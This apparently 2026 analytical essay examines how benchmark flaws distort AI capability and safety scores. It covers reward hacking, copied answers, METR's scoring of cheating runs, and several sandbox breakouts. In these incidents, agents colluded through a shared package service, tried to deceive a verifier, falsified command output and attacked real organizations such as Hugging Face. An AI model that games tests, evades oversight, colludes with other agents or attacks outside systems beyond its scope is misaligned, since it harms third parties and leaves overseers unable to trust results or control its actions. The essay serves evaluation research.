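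The prompts in the text games didn't mention reading other files. In the command-line tasks, a note in the folder described what the solution and tests were for but didn't tell the agent to stay out. In one of those runs, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, said so in its final report, and offered to redo the task without them. The run is logged as a hack, which is correct by the log's definition, but it looks more like a misunderstanding about what was allowed. In a run where the prompt did forbid reading the folder's contents, GLM-5.2 ran the files there, then reasoned that the instruction ruled out reading them but didn't mention running them.

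The agent's motive doesn't matter under NIST's approach to cheating, but it can still be unclear whether a leaked answer had any effect. If an agent reads the reference solution and then writes its own program, no log can show what it would have written otherwise.

A similar problem arises when a model relies on memory, because the records cover only the run itself and can't show where the model learned something earlier. In a CVE-Bench run that Mohl and colleagues examined, Claude Opus 4.6 needed a secret key and used the right one, apparently recalling it from training. The two reviewing models and the human grader all scored the run as a potential violation, unsure whether it was a leak or a fair use of public knowledge.

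Bad work can also look like exploitation. Detectors in the TRACE study tended to attribute degenerate solutions to poor engineering, and sometimes treated the user's acceptance of the work as proof that nothing was wrong. TRACE labels those solutions as hacks, but an evaluator examining an ordinary run has no such label.

The records also don't show what the designers intended, unless someone wrote it down. A reader couldn't tell from a FieldWorkArena log whether the benchmark's missing answer check was an oversight or a choice.

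## How do the two faults distort measurements of capability?

A capability score should be the share of tasks that a model can do. Each successful exploit adds a false pass, which raises the score. A broken environment usually lowers it. If a website changes and the verifier still checks for the old page, correct work fails. If a software package won't install, the agent may never finish. This also lowers the score, though it isn't strictly a false fail because the agent didn't do the task. A poor criterion can raise or lower the score. SWE-bench Verified, for example, accepted a wrong patch for seaborn and rejects correct ones for pylint.

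### A worked example with 100 tasks

The errors combine in a simple sum:

$$\text{observed score} = \text{true solves} - \text{false fails} + \text{false passes}$$

A true solve is a run in which the agent did the task, whatever the verifier reported. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, and each model attempts every task once. Model A has 60 true solves, but unfair tests reject 5 of them. It can't do another 30 tasks, but each contains a flaw that would let it pass anyway, and it exploits the flaw in 3 of them. It fails the other 10. Its score is 58, only two points below its number of true solves, although eight of the verdicts are wrong.

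Model B has the same abilities and faces the same unfair tests, but it exploits 9 of the 30 flawed tasks. Model C also exploits 9, but it completes only 57 tasks properly.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True solves | 60 | 60 | 57 |
| False fails | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Flawed tasks it can't do honestly | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Share of those it exploits | 10% | 30% | 30% |
| False passes | 3 | 9 | 9 |
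| Observed score | 58 | 64 | 61 |

A and B are equally capable, so the six-point gap between them comes entirely from B's readiness to exploit flaws. Such readiness can easily reverse the ranking of two models that differ only slightly in ability. C is three points less capable than A but scores three points higher. It would tie with A by exploiting 6 of the 30 flawed tasks, and every exploit after that increases its lead.

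Models do differ by this much. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports tentative results from a benchmark of deliberately exploitable environments, in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in about 30%.

If reviewers read every transcript and rescore every exploit as a failure, A and B both drop to 55 and C drops to 52. The order is then right, though all three scores are still five points too low. If the reviewers catch only two-thirds of the exploits, A gets 56, B gets 58 and C gets 55. C is back behind A, but B still leads A when the two should be tied.

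Running the tasks more often wouldn't fix this. Repeats average out luck, but B would keep exploiting flaws at the same rate, so the error bars would narrow around 64, which is the wrong value.

The two errors also affect strong and weak models differently. A verifier can wrongly fail only correct work, so unfair tests can lower a model's score more if it solves more tasks. Weaker models can gain more from exploits, which raise the score only on tasks the model would otherwise have failed. BenchJack, which solved no tasks, is the extreme case. On a benchmark that the best models have nearly mastered, unfair tests matter more than exploits and may account for much of the remaining gap to 100%.

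### Copied answers and reordered rankings on SWE-bench

IQuest-Coder-V1, the model that copied answers from the code's history, had a published SWE-bench score of 81.4%. According to Wang and colleagues, it copied roughly a quarter of its correct answers. The tests were not faulty, since the copied fixes were correct.

Copied answers made up a quarter of the model's 81.4% score, or about 20 points, so it solved about 61% of the problems by itself. Its true ability was probably higher, because it might have solved some of the copied problems if it hadn't found the answers. We can only conclude from the published figures that its score without copying would have been between 61%, if it failed all of those problems, and 81%, if it solved them all. If it solved them at the same rate as the rest, its score would have been about 77%.

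Other models gained far less from flaws on the same benchmark. CAISI searched its SWE-bench Verified transcripts, which covered one run per model on each of 498 tasks. It found that OpenAI's o3 had passed two tasks by reading newer versions of the code, and that o4-mini had passed five by fitting its code to the tests. These passes added 0.4 percentage points to o3's score and 1.0 to o4-mini's. CAISI found no successful cheating of either kind by GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 or DeepSeek's R1-0528, though its tool may have missed some.

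Subtracting the same amount from every score therefore can't correct a leaderboard. A flaw that added 20 points to one model's score may have added nothing to another's, and the only way to find out is to look at each model's runs.

Weak tests can reorder a leaderboard even if no model cheats. Kang, one of the researchers behind the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, said in the talk *AI Agent Benchmarks Are Broken* (2025) that correcting the problems in SWE-bench Verified changes about 24% of its rankings. The figure comes from *UTBoost* (2025), a paper from Kang's group, which used a language model to write extra tests and found patches that passed the original tests but failed the new ones. The 2.3% inflation that Zhu and colleagues cited also comes from this paper.

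An average error of 2.3% can change 24% of the rankings if many entries have nearly the same score. An entry can also change places because its neighbor's score was wrong, so the 24% is not the share of agents with badly inflated scores. Still, a reader who used the old leaderboard to choose between two closely ranked agents could have picked the wrong one.

False fails can also change how models rank. A model that has memorized the published fix, as GPT-5.2 had memorized Django's, can pass an unfair test that an equally skilled model fails, and so rank higher.

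### METR's rates of reward hacking in 2025

Wang and colleagues also write that METR, the evaluation organization, saw o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reward hack in more than 30% of evaluation runs. That figure comes from *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, which METR published in June 2025, and covers only o3's runs on RE-Bench, a small suite of open-ended machine learning research tasks. On HCAST, a larger and more varied suite, o3's rate was below 1%.

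RE-Bench tasks let an agent check its score while it works, which may explain part of the difference in cheating rates between the two suites. The difference is too large for a single rate to describe the model. METR uses both suites for its best-known measurement, so the mix of tasks affects how much cheating METR has to deal with.

### How METR scores runs that cheat

That measurement is the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, in the time a human expert needs, at which an agent should succeed half the time. The agent itself may be much faster. METR gives the agent a large set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and runs each one several times. It then fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task. The curve can be written as

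$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^k},$$

where $t$ is the human time for a task, $k$ sets how quickly success declines with length, and $h$ is the horizon, since $P$ equals one half when $t = h$.

Before fitting the curve, METR looks for reward hacks. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, staff flag others by hand, and several people review the flagged runs and decide whether to change their scores. METR also repairs broken tasks and restarts runs when its own infrastructure fails, which removes some of the errors that make scores too low.

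Under METR's standard rule, a run in which the model cheats counts as a failure. This rule greatly affected the results when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. The model had the highest detected rate of cheating of any public model that METR had tested with the same simple agent harness. In one case, it used intermediate submissions to learn about a task's hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In both cases, the environment seems to have failed to keep protected material from the agent, which is an implementation bug.

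METR estimated Sol's time horizon at about 11.3 hours under the standard rule. Counting the cheating runs as successes raised the estimate to more than 270 hours, while dropping them gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

An invented example shows how a change in scoring can have such a large effect. Suppose an agent passes 90% of one-hour tasks. On 16-hour tasks, it succeeds without cheating in 45% of runs, cheats in 30% and fails in 25%. Fitting the curve to only these two task lengths gives the horizons below, shown beside METR's estimates for Sol.

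| Treatment of cheating runs | Invented agent's pass rate on 16-hour tasks | Invented agent's horizon | Estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 45% | 13 hours | 11.3 hours (5 to 40) |
| Drop | 64% | 44 hours | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) |
| Count as successes | 75% | 256 hours | More than 270 hours |

When cheating counts as success, the invented agent's odds of passing fall from 9 to 1 on one-hour tasks to 3 to 1 on 16-hour tasks. If making tasks 16 times longer again cuts the odds to a third again, they reach even at 256 hours. This estimate extends a shallow curve far beyond the data, because the agent never attempted a task nearly that long.

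METR's real estimate has many more data points, but few for long tasks. According to The Decoder, only five of the suite's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable and a measurement of 270 hours far outside the usable range. Dropping the cheating runs also left no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

Earlier in the year, METR (2026) had estimated in a note on the method's limits that the uncertainty was usually about a factor of two in each direction, and larger for the newest models. Switching from one extreme rule to the other changed Sol's estimate by a factor of more than 20.

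The choice also changed Sol's place among its rivals. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that an estimate of 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, another Anthropic model. The Decoder puts the earlier estimate for Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. Sol is therefore either behind Mythos Preview or far ahead of it, depending on how one treats the same transcripts.

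Each rule for scoring a cheating run assumes something about how the run would have gone without the flaw. Counting the run as a failure assumes that the agent would have failed, and counting it as a success assumes that it would have succeeded. Dropping the run assumes that the agent would have succeeded about as often as in the remaining runs, which is doubtful if agents mostly cheat when they are stuck.

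METR's standard rule seems the best of the three for describing what an agent has shown it can do, but it can underrate a capable model that takes a shortcut it didn't need. If two models could do the same tasks honestly but only one cheats on some of them, the one that cheats gets a lower time horizon and is wrongly ranked as less capable. The rule is also less suitable for deciding whether a model might be dangerous, because ruling out a dangerous ability requires knowing how capable the model might plausibly be.

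METR did not treat any of the three numbers as a robust measurement of Sol. It still concluded that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models and could not fully automate AI research and development. It based this reasonable conclusion on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, though those scores came from OpenAI, whose model METR was evaluating.

Later measurements make the highest figure look even less likely. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the horizons of public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. The tasks differ from those in the June evaluation, but it would be odd if Sol had already reached a horizon ten times as long.

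Rescoring runs that cheated removes only some of the false passes. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or using strategies that the task disallows. An agent that does careless work and passes a weak test has done neither, so its run still counts as a success. METR tries to prevent this by choosing self-contained tasks with clear criteria. It also reports that agents' performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. Much of that drop could come from work that passes the tests but that nobody would want to use.

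### A head start on AISI's hardest network

A fault in the environment can also make a task easier without producing a false pass. In December 2026, AISI reported on Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range so far. A cyber range is a simulated computer network for practicing attacks and defense. Zero Energy is meant to test whether a model can discover and carry out an attack by itself on a company network with no planted way in, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

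Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the test network with the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra broke in on all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

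However, a setup error had given the models more access at the start than AISI intended, which Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes as a head start. The error is an implementation bug, but the models didn't need to misbehave to benefit from it. The verifier correctly recorded that they had compromised the network, but they did so from an easier starting position than the test was supposed to provide. A reviewer could search the transcripts for cheating, find none, and still have a score that overstated the models' ability.

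AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) nevertheless concluded that the models could compromise a better-secured network without human help. It also concluded that cyber capability had advanced rapidly since April, when Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, an AISI simulation of a small, weakly defended network. AISI said the new results supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability.

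The conclusion rests on what the models did once they had started. They identified attack paths that AISI had not built into its ranges. They also formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen there before. Extra access can shorten an attack, but it doesn't explain these abilities. If Sol's runs had the same setup error, its failures also show that the extra access was not enough by itself.

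The result is therefore good evidence that the Astra models can break into a hardened network from the position they were given. It is weaker evidence that they could do so from the intended position, although their 12 successes in 12 attempts suggest that they could have handled a somewhat harder task.

The error may have affected the published times and costs more than the pass rate. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per solution, and GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and $429. These figures would have been higher if the models had needed to complete any parts of the attack that the extra access let them skip. The comparison between the two models should be more reliable than either model's figures alone, as long as the extra access gave both the same advantage.

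AISI chose the other conditions that made the test easier. It switched off the models' cyber safeguards and left the network undefended. These choices aren't faults, because the aim was to measure what the models can do, but they limit what the result means for the real world. As Thesis9 points out, the result doesn't show that someone using the public version could break into an actual company.

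### Which capability does an exploit show?

The whole task in Zero Energy was to find an unplanned weakness, so it may seem inconsistent to subtract points when a model finds one in another test. A model that extracts hidden answers from a well-built harness has done something difficult, perhaps more difficult than the task it was avoiding.

Some evidence supports this view. CAISI looked for agents that had solved Cybench exercises by finding solutions online, and found only GPT-5 (three instances) and o3 (one). CAISI describes both models as more recent and more capable. Sol's methods in the METR evaluation also required some understanding of how the tests worked.

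Other successful exploits required little skill. In one SWE-bench Verified task, a program's built-in check failed under certain conditions, and the description suggested how to deal with the underlying problem. o4-mini disabled the check instead. The agents that overloaded a server on CVE-Bench, including GPT-4o, showed that they could take a fragile server offline, but not that they understood the vulnerability they were supposed to use. Because several models found the same loopholes, the passes are better evidence of flaws in the tasks than of the models' abilities.

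A score is meant to be evidence of what a model will do elsewhere, but a score earned through an exploit is evidence of a different ability from the one the test is supposed to measure. IQuest-Coder-V1 copied answers from a project's history, which showed that it could search that history, as real programmers often do. But the fix for a new fault isn't in the history yet, so the copied answers don't show how the model would handle one. Similarly, an agent that finds a published solution to a security exercise has shown that it can search the web, which would help a real attacker only if somebody had already published an attack on the same target.

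Time horizons make the mismatch especially clear. A task's length measures how hard it is to do, but a model that steals the answer avoids doing the task, and the theft needn't take any longer when the honest solution takes 20 hours than when it takes one. Crediting Sol with a horizon of 270 hours, which Transformer translates into nearly seven working weeks, therefore requires assuming that a model shows it can do long tasks by getting hold of the answer to one.

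Skill at breaking test software is still worth measuring, particularly in models that will have access to important systems. But the number of exploits in ordinary evaluations measures that skill poorly, because it also depends on whether the model uses the exploits it finds. An evaluator can measure the skill more directly by telling the model to cheat, as Zeng and colleagues did.

METR believes that prompts and the exact wording of instructions affect how often models cheat. peralice tested this by adding one line to the prompt of an exploitable environment, telling the model that it was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behavior. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 was equally able to take the shortcut with or without the added line, so a score that counted its shortcuts as successes would have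 fallen even though its capability had not changed.

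## How have the sandboxes around test agents been broken?

The setup error in Zero Energy gave the models a head start inside a simulated network. Other faults, disclosed in July and August 2026, had worse effects because agents left the test and in several cases broke into real organizations' systems. The tests measured cybersecurity skills, and most required agents to break into a target, so an agent that left the test was usually looking for something to attack.

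The two most detailed disclosures concern incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. At OpenAI, agents exploited previously unknown flaws in software that their sandboxes relied on. At Anthropic, a configuration mistake had left the test machines connected to the internet, so agents could get online without breaking through any barrier.

### The package service behind OpenAI's sandboxes

ExploitGym is a benchmark of attacks on real software. Each task specifies a known weakness in a program, which the agent must exploit to retrieve a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI uses the benchmark to find out what a model could do if misused, so it had switched off the filters that block such work in its public products.

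According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents worked in isolated virtual computers in the cloud, with no direct internet access. To let them install software packages, OpenAI hosted a package service, a third-party program that could download packages from the internet for them.

This design was reasonable, but it made the sandbox only as secure as the package service. It also weakened the isolation OpenAI intended between agents, because they shared the service and, until early July, many also shared a login to it.

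### Warnings in May, June and July

Agents had begun to misuse the package service two months earlier, during training. On May 8, one of them had to complete a spreadsheet using online documents that its sandbox couldn't reach. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the task was made impossible by accident. The agent tried to make the package service fetch the documents and failed, but it left a file on the service.

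On May 12, another agent lacked a protein database file its task needed, so it left a note on the service asking other agents to upload the file if they found it. Agents that came across such notes added their own. Their login allowed them to write to the service, so they didn't need a software flaw to do this. By May 26, agents had also found a flaw that let them send requests to the internet through the service.

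Around that time, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access, but this didn't lead to a wider response.

A second warning came on June 27, the day after agents exploited another flaw to gain administrator rights over the service, when a monitoring tool reported suspicious scanning of OpenAI's research network. Investigating staff traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the package service both as a message board and as a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

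The agents then used the service so heavily that it crashed on July 4. Investigators found clear signs of a break-in the next day, took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Over the following days OpenAI blocked the known flaws and rebuilt the service, which erased the messages. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7.

OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the July break-in didn't know about the message board or how much the communication between agents mattered. But its staff had identified the board on June 27, more than a week before. That information evidently didn't reach the people who decided whether to restart.

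The July repairs addressed the incident mainly as a security flaw in one program. They closed the known flaws, but agents still had tasks they couldn't do and still shared a service, which were the conditions that had led them to look for flaws.

### From the package service to Hugging Face

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened next. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts.

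OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, some with budgets large enough to run for days. By July 8, agents had found a new way to leave messages on the rebuilt service and had regained internet access through it. About 1,200 agents eventually used the main message board. By July 13, they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, which let agents build on discoveries made in other runs.

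About 95% of these agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. In a July 28 update to its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) described the research model as a prototype it had never intended to release.

On July 9, an agent took over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company. The application was running a related security benchmark, and it gave the agents a more convenient base on the internet than the package service. Modal's chief technology officer told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the platform was not compromised and that the customer had left the application open to anyone on the internet.

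The agents then turned to Hugging Face, a platform where people publish AI models and datasets, because they suspected it held material related to their tasks. On July 10, one of them found 14 working user credentials that had leaked into a public dataset, and shared them on the message board. On July 11, agents exploited unknown flaws in the way Hugging Face processed uploaded data. At first they could only read files from its servers, but by the afternoon they could run their own commands.

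About 700 agents took part in the attack. In less than 13 hours, they went from controlling a small part of one system to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers. By July 13, when Hugging Face shut them out, they had run code in 41 of its production data-processing units, copied four private code repositories and obtained some private data.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI didn't yet know that its own agents were responsible.

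OpenAI found out that the agents had broken into Hugging Face because they had also resumed attacking OpenAI. On July 19, a security alert flagged unusual activity involving the package service, and investigators discovered that agents had gained full control of a group of research servers. OpenAI also found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed on July 20 that it had already replaced two of those credentials in response to the break-in. OpenAI disclosed its role the next day, almost two weeks after the agents had regained internet access.

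OpenAI already had software that reads models' written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, but wasn't running it on these evaluations. The company says the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But catching this incident is a fairly easy test for the current version, because OpenAI improved its monitoring after learning what had happened.

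### The 198 tasks that no model had solved

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Yet 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack were among those 198. An unsolved task was therefore more than 40 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

METR's explanation is that many of the unsolved tasks were impossible. The benchmark's developers start from a known weakness in a program, but they can't always easily tell whether an attacker could use it to retrieve anything. The agent that started the main message board had such a task. It spent seven hours looking for ways to cheat or exploit the program, and concluded that the weakness affected only output the program threw away. Its first message asked other agents for ideas.

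Some of the 198 tasks may have been possible but too hard. But METR reports that the benchmark's creators consider 30–40% of all its tasks, or at least 269, impossible by the intended route. If that estimate is right, OpenAI's models must have obtained correct flags on some of those impossible tasks by other means.

Impossible tasks and long reasoning both contributed. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board the longer it let them reason, and it had let some of them reason far longer than its public products allow. The two causes are hard to separate because an agent that solves its task can submit the answer and stop, while an agent with an impossible task keeps working until its budget runs out and has more time to find the board. Most agents with unsolved tasks may never have found it, since only about 1,200 of the tens of thousands did.

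ExploitGym's impossible tasks were made impossible by accident, and OpenAI describes them as lacking a "safe exit". In τ-bench, by contrast, the agent is meant to refuse the impossible airline tasks.

### A check that OpenAI had left out

METR found that looking for solutions online was only part of the agents' aim, although OpenAI's technical report mostly describes them as doing that. Within hours of starting the main message board, agents had worked out from public information about the benchmark how to produce the flag for any task, so they no longer needed to steal the answers.

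But the instructions told them to use only the specified weakness and warned that any other approach would fail. Some agents had also read the ExploitGym paper, which describes a check on how the agent obtained the flag. They concluded that the verifier would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in any other way. Much of their later work was finding out how the verifier worked so that they could deceive it.

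METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to classify the reasons 100 agents gave for joining the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment. Of these agents, 97 wanted access to the verifier or information about it, and 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts. The verifier was the main motive for roughly 60%, and the solutions or records were for roughly 30%. METR didn't have time to check these classifications in detail. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, and METR says it can't rule out misleading analysis.

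The agents attacked another company partly to get around a safeguard that worried them, but OpenAI had left it out of its version of the benchmark. OpenAI's verifier checked only whether the flag was correct, so the agents could have passed on the first day by submitting the flags they had worked out.

The evaluation had a weak criterion as well as a breakable sandbox, because OpenAI's verifier, like the library's three thin tests, would have accepted a correct answer from an agent that hadn't done the task. The stricter check described in the paper better measures the intended skill. But it would not have helped the agents whose tasks were impossible, and they had a reason to keep going because they believed it was in place.

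The agents' efforts to deceive the verifier also damaged the evidence. Agents had falsified the displayed result of a command in at least 96 of the transcripts METR examined. All the cases it found were small and obvious tests, though it couldn't exclude subtler ones. But OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors. Both statements can be true only if those logs differ from the transcripts METR received, or if the two organizations mean different things by tampering.

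### Irregular's open connection

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Anthropic's review of 141,006 evaluation runs in which its model Claude could have obtained internet access. The company found three incidents, covering six runs, in which Claude gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. Four of the six runs affected the same organization.

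All three incidents involved test environments from Irregular, a company that designs and helps run security evaluations for AI developers. The tasks were capture-the-flag exercises. Claude's prompt described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding with Irregular, and neither company noticed until the review.

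Claude reached the internet through an open connection. It then got into the organizations' systems with basic methods, such as guessing weak passwords and using services that didn't require a login. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, had needed to exploit several previously unknown flaws.

The open connection was an implementation bug, and it made the prompt false. Irregular could have fixed this by closing the connection, or Anthropic could have told Claude that the connection was open and which systems were off limits. The prompt set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag, and Anthropic thinks a clear statement of scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet.

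Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. This could understate how often Claude attacks real systems when it has the chance, because many of the runs may never have brought it near one. The initial count of three incidents was also too low. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a larger search in August found a fourth, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accessed outside systems in January.

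These intrusions went unnoticed for much longer than the one at Hugging Face. The earliest of the first three incidents happened in April, and the two organizations that Anthropic reached had not detected anything. The January case was discovered after about seven months. Anthropic has since agreed to an independent investigation by METR.

### How the three models responded to signs of a real target

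Designers of security exercises deliberately include realistic details, so a model can't conclude from a realistic target alone that it has left a simulation. In each of the first three incidents, though, stronger signs appeared as the run went on, and the three models responded to them differently.

The fictional company in Claude Opus 4.7's exercise happened to share its name with a real website. When Claude had trouble reaching the simulated target, it found the real company online and attacked that instead. In all four runs, it eventually recognized in its written reasoning that the system was real. In two, it decided that the real company must be part of the exercise. It didn't stop in any of the four runs, and it obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of real data.

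Claude Mythos 5 considered that it might be online but decided that it wasn't. It planned to publish a malicious software package on a public registry, where it expected the fictional company to download it. Early in the run, it reasoned that this would be unacceptable on the real internet. But it didn't recognize the genuine organizations that vouched for the security of its connections, and it took the systems' 2026 date, which was also genuine, as evidence that someone had staged them.

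Claude never returned to the question, even though it had to find an email provider and register a real account to publish the package. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that automatically scans new packages, and Claude used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure.

The third model, an internal research version of Claude, couldn't reach its simulated target, so it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into an application belonging to a real company. For most of the run it assumed that everything it found was simulated. It ended the attack after it noticed that the compromised machine belonged to a cloud account unconnected to the exercise and concluded that the target was real.

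Anthropic is cautious about reading this as steady improvement from the oldest of the three models, Opus 4.7, to the newest, the research model, because the incidents weren't a controlled comparison. The exercises differed, so the models saw different evidence, and a cloud account unrelated to the task may be a clearer sign than a website with the right company name. Apart from Opus 4.7, each model's behavior is known from only one run.

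### OpenAI, Meta and Moonshot

Irregular's mistake also affected other developers. On August 4, OpenAI (2026) reported that its models had reached the internet during Irregular's exercises after being told they had no access. In one test, the name of a fictional target again matched a real domain, and a model broke into the real website.

Meta disclosed a similar case the next day. Its model Muse Spark 1.1 was attempting a capture-the-flag exercise when it exploited a security weakness in another organization's systems, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026). A Meta spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, cites a person familiar with the matter as saying that the model also changed the hacked company's internal systems.

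One vendor's configuration exposed outside organizations to models from three developers. Meta attributes the error to Irregular, while Anthropic describes a shared misunderstanding and says it is approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible.

Kimi K3, an openly available model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reached the internet from another test environment without attacking anyone. The security firm Frontier Security was testing the model's defensive skills in a sandbox developed by AISI. The Next Web's *China’s Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026) reports that the model downloaded the benchmark's published answers and read the solution. Engadget's *Chinese AI model Moonshot Kimi K3 also escaped its testing environment* reports that it used a misconfiguration, not an unknown software flaw.

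This had the same effect on the test as when an agent copied the telecom labels on Terminal-Bench 3, and it harmed only the measurement, although several headlines called it an escape or a breakout.

### AISI's deliberate internet access

In AISI's own incident, the institute had deliberately given agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under conditions closer to those of a human attacker (*Incident Report*, 2026). AISI had also disabled the developers' misuse filters. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also contrasts this deliberate access with the accidental access at Irregular.

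AISI compared two simulated networks in 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (about a fifth). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. Another agent posted public messages on GitHub offering to cooperate with agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had left behind. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

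On July 28, AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system. The institute stopped all the runs within about an hour of the alert, but the behavior had begun on July 25. It had no live monitoring specific to this evaluation.

AISI says this wasn't a sandbox escape, which is right in the sense that the agents used a connection they were allowed to use and didn't try to break into AISI's other systems. But AISI had authorized attacks only on the simulated networks, and no technical control enforced that limit. According to OpenAI's account of the incident, the prompt listed the networks in scope and some systems that were not, but didn't specify what the agents were allowed to do on the open internet.

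In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led agents to believe, wrongly, that they couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond its scope. Their situation was similar to that of an agent given an impossible ExploitGym task, although their challenge did have a solution. AISI doesn't think the mistake fully explains the behavior, because in some runs agents went out of bounds even though they had the information they needed to solve the task as intended.

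The table below shows what failed in each case. "Software" means a flaw in a program, "configuration" a wrong setting, "task" a faulty exercise or verifier, and "instruction" a false or incomplete prompt.

| Incident | What failed | How it failed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models and Hugging Face | Software and task | The package service and Hugging Face had unknown flaws. Many tasks were probably impossible, and OpenAI's verifier didn't check how agents obtained the flag. |
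| Claude at Irregular | Configuration and instruction | The test machines were online. The prompt denied this and set no limits on where to look. |
| OpenAI's models at Irregular | Configuration and instruction | The test machines were online, and the models were told that they weren't. |
| Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 at Irregular | Configuration | The model could reach the internet by mistake. |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3 | Configuration | The sandbox let the model reach the internet, where the answers were public. |
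| AISI's simulated networks | Task and instruction | Some prompts made a solvable challenge look unsolvable. The agents had internet access on purpose but no explicit rules for using it. |

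## How do the two faults distort evaluations of safety?

The agents in the summer's incidents were taking capability tests, but people later argued about propensity. They debated whether these models tend to break rules and harm outsiders, or whether a well-behaved model would have done the same in such badly prepared exercises. A broken environment or an unclear goal can make this hard to judge even when the transcript is complete and everyone agrees on what happened.

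### From conduct in a test to a disposition

In a propensity evaluation, the evaluator uses a model's behavior in a test to infer how it tends to act elsewhere. This works only if the evaluator knows how the model interpreted its situation and the model had an acceptable way to behave.

Bayes' rule shows how much a single run is worth as evidence. If $A$ is an attack on an outside system, then

$$\frac{P(\text{reckless}\mid A)}{P(\text{careful}\mid A)} = \frac{P(\text{reckless})}{P(\text{careful})}\times\frac{P(A\mid \text{reckless})}{P(A\mid \text{careful})}.$$

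When a model attacks outsiders, the evaluator's odds that it is reckless should be multiplied by the reckless model's attack rate divided by the careful model's. Suppose the prompt correctly states that the internet connection is live, and a reckless model attacks in 80% of runs while a careful one attacks in 5% (these numbers are invented). An attack then multiplies the odds by 16. Now suppose the prompt wrongly states that nothing the model can reach is real. The careful model has little reason to hold back and attacks in 60% of runs, while the reckless one attacks in 90%, so an attack multiplies the odds by only 1.5. The harm to outsiders is the same, but the attack is now weak evidence that the model is reckless.

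An evaluator who doesn't know about the false statement may therefore condemn a careful model. Knowing about it may instead lead the evaluator to excuse a reckless model that would have attacked anyway.

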